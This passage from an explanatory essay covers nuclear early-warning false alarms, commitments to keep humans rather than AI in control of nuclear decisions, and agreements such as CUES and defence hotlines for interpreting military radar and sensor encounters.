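Stanislav Petrov could not get two-sensor confirmation in time. The radars could not yet have seen missiles that the satellites had just reported, so the lack of a radar detection was not evidence either way. He doubted the new satellite system and reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, though he later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. He was right, but his reasoning depended on a guess about American strategy, and a small first salvo aimed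 at the Soviet leadership was not impossible.

Sensors can also agree that something is flying without showing what it carries, a problem that did not arise in these alarms. Norway's 1995 research rocket was real, so accurate satellites and radars would both have detected it, but they could not have shown Russian officers its payload. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews.

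### Keeping people in control

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in making a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not made as clear a public promise.

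The American commitment covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order to fire, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to fire. Under that statement, software could merge the satellite and radar data, put "attack, 95%" on a screen, and leave the decision formally human. In 1979 people had full control over the weapons and still put bombers and fighters on alert because of exercise data. A promise of human control does more good if it also requires that officers can reach the original sensors without going through the software.

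### What existing agreements cover

Most agreements about dangerous encounters restrict what crews do. Few deal with how crews should interpret what they detect.

| Agreement | Rule for behaviour | Help with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accident agreement, 1971 | Notify the other side of unidentified objects on warning systems that could risk nuclear war | Lets the other side explain them |
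| US-Soviet incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | No simulated attacks on the other side's ships | Regular meetings to review incidents |
| US-Soviet launch notification agreement, 1988 | Announce long-range missile launches in advance | Tells warning crews what to expect |
| CUES, 2014 | Generally avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radar | Treats such aiming as a simulated attack |
| Japan-South Korea document, 2024 | Safe distance and radio procedures | A quicker way to ask about a signal |

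CUES comes closest to giving a radar signal an agreed meaning. The text quoted by Japan's ministry warns that other forces may have authority to respond to perceived hostile intent, then lists aiming fire-control radar among actions "the prudent commander might generally avoid". This is only advice, although Asia Business Daily calls it a prohibition. The text does not explain how to prove which radar was on, and the passage appears under a heading for naval ships, so it is a poor fit for an encounter between two fighters.

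The launch agreements help more with interpreting sensor data, because an announced launch changes what a warning crew should expect before any sensor detects it. In 2000 the United States and Russia also agreed to run a centre in Moscow where their officers would share early-warning data, but it never opened. Such a centre could have quickly exposed a fault like the one in 1983, if American officers had been able to show that no missile had left its silo and Soviet officers had believed them.

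A hotline lets one state ask another about an incident, but only if someone answers. Japan and China set up a line between their defence ministries in March 2023, and their ministers reaffirmed in June 2024 that it would operate reliably. After the radar incident it did not appear to be working, according to sources cited in Jiji Press' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025). The two countries had also held only three of the annual meetings meant to accompany the communication arrangements they began in 2018. A senior Japanese officer told Jiji that misunderstandings are more likely without good relations in normal times. The regular American-Soviet reviews may have mattered for the same reason, since they gave officers practice in discussing incidents without the press present.

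American and Chinese officers still meet. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) reports that a working group on military safety at sea and in the air met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May. According to the Chinese account, both sides agreed that communication helps prevent misjudgement.

Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If an uncrewed aircraft locked its radar on to a ship, officials might use such a channel to ask whether a person or the software had done it. The answer would probably take hours, because engineers would have to read the aircraft's logs. A crew with three minutes to decide how to respond would need a prior agreement on what a radar lock by an uncrewed aircraft means.
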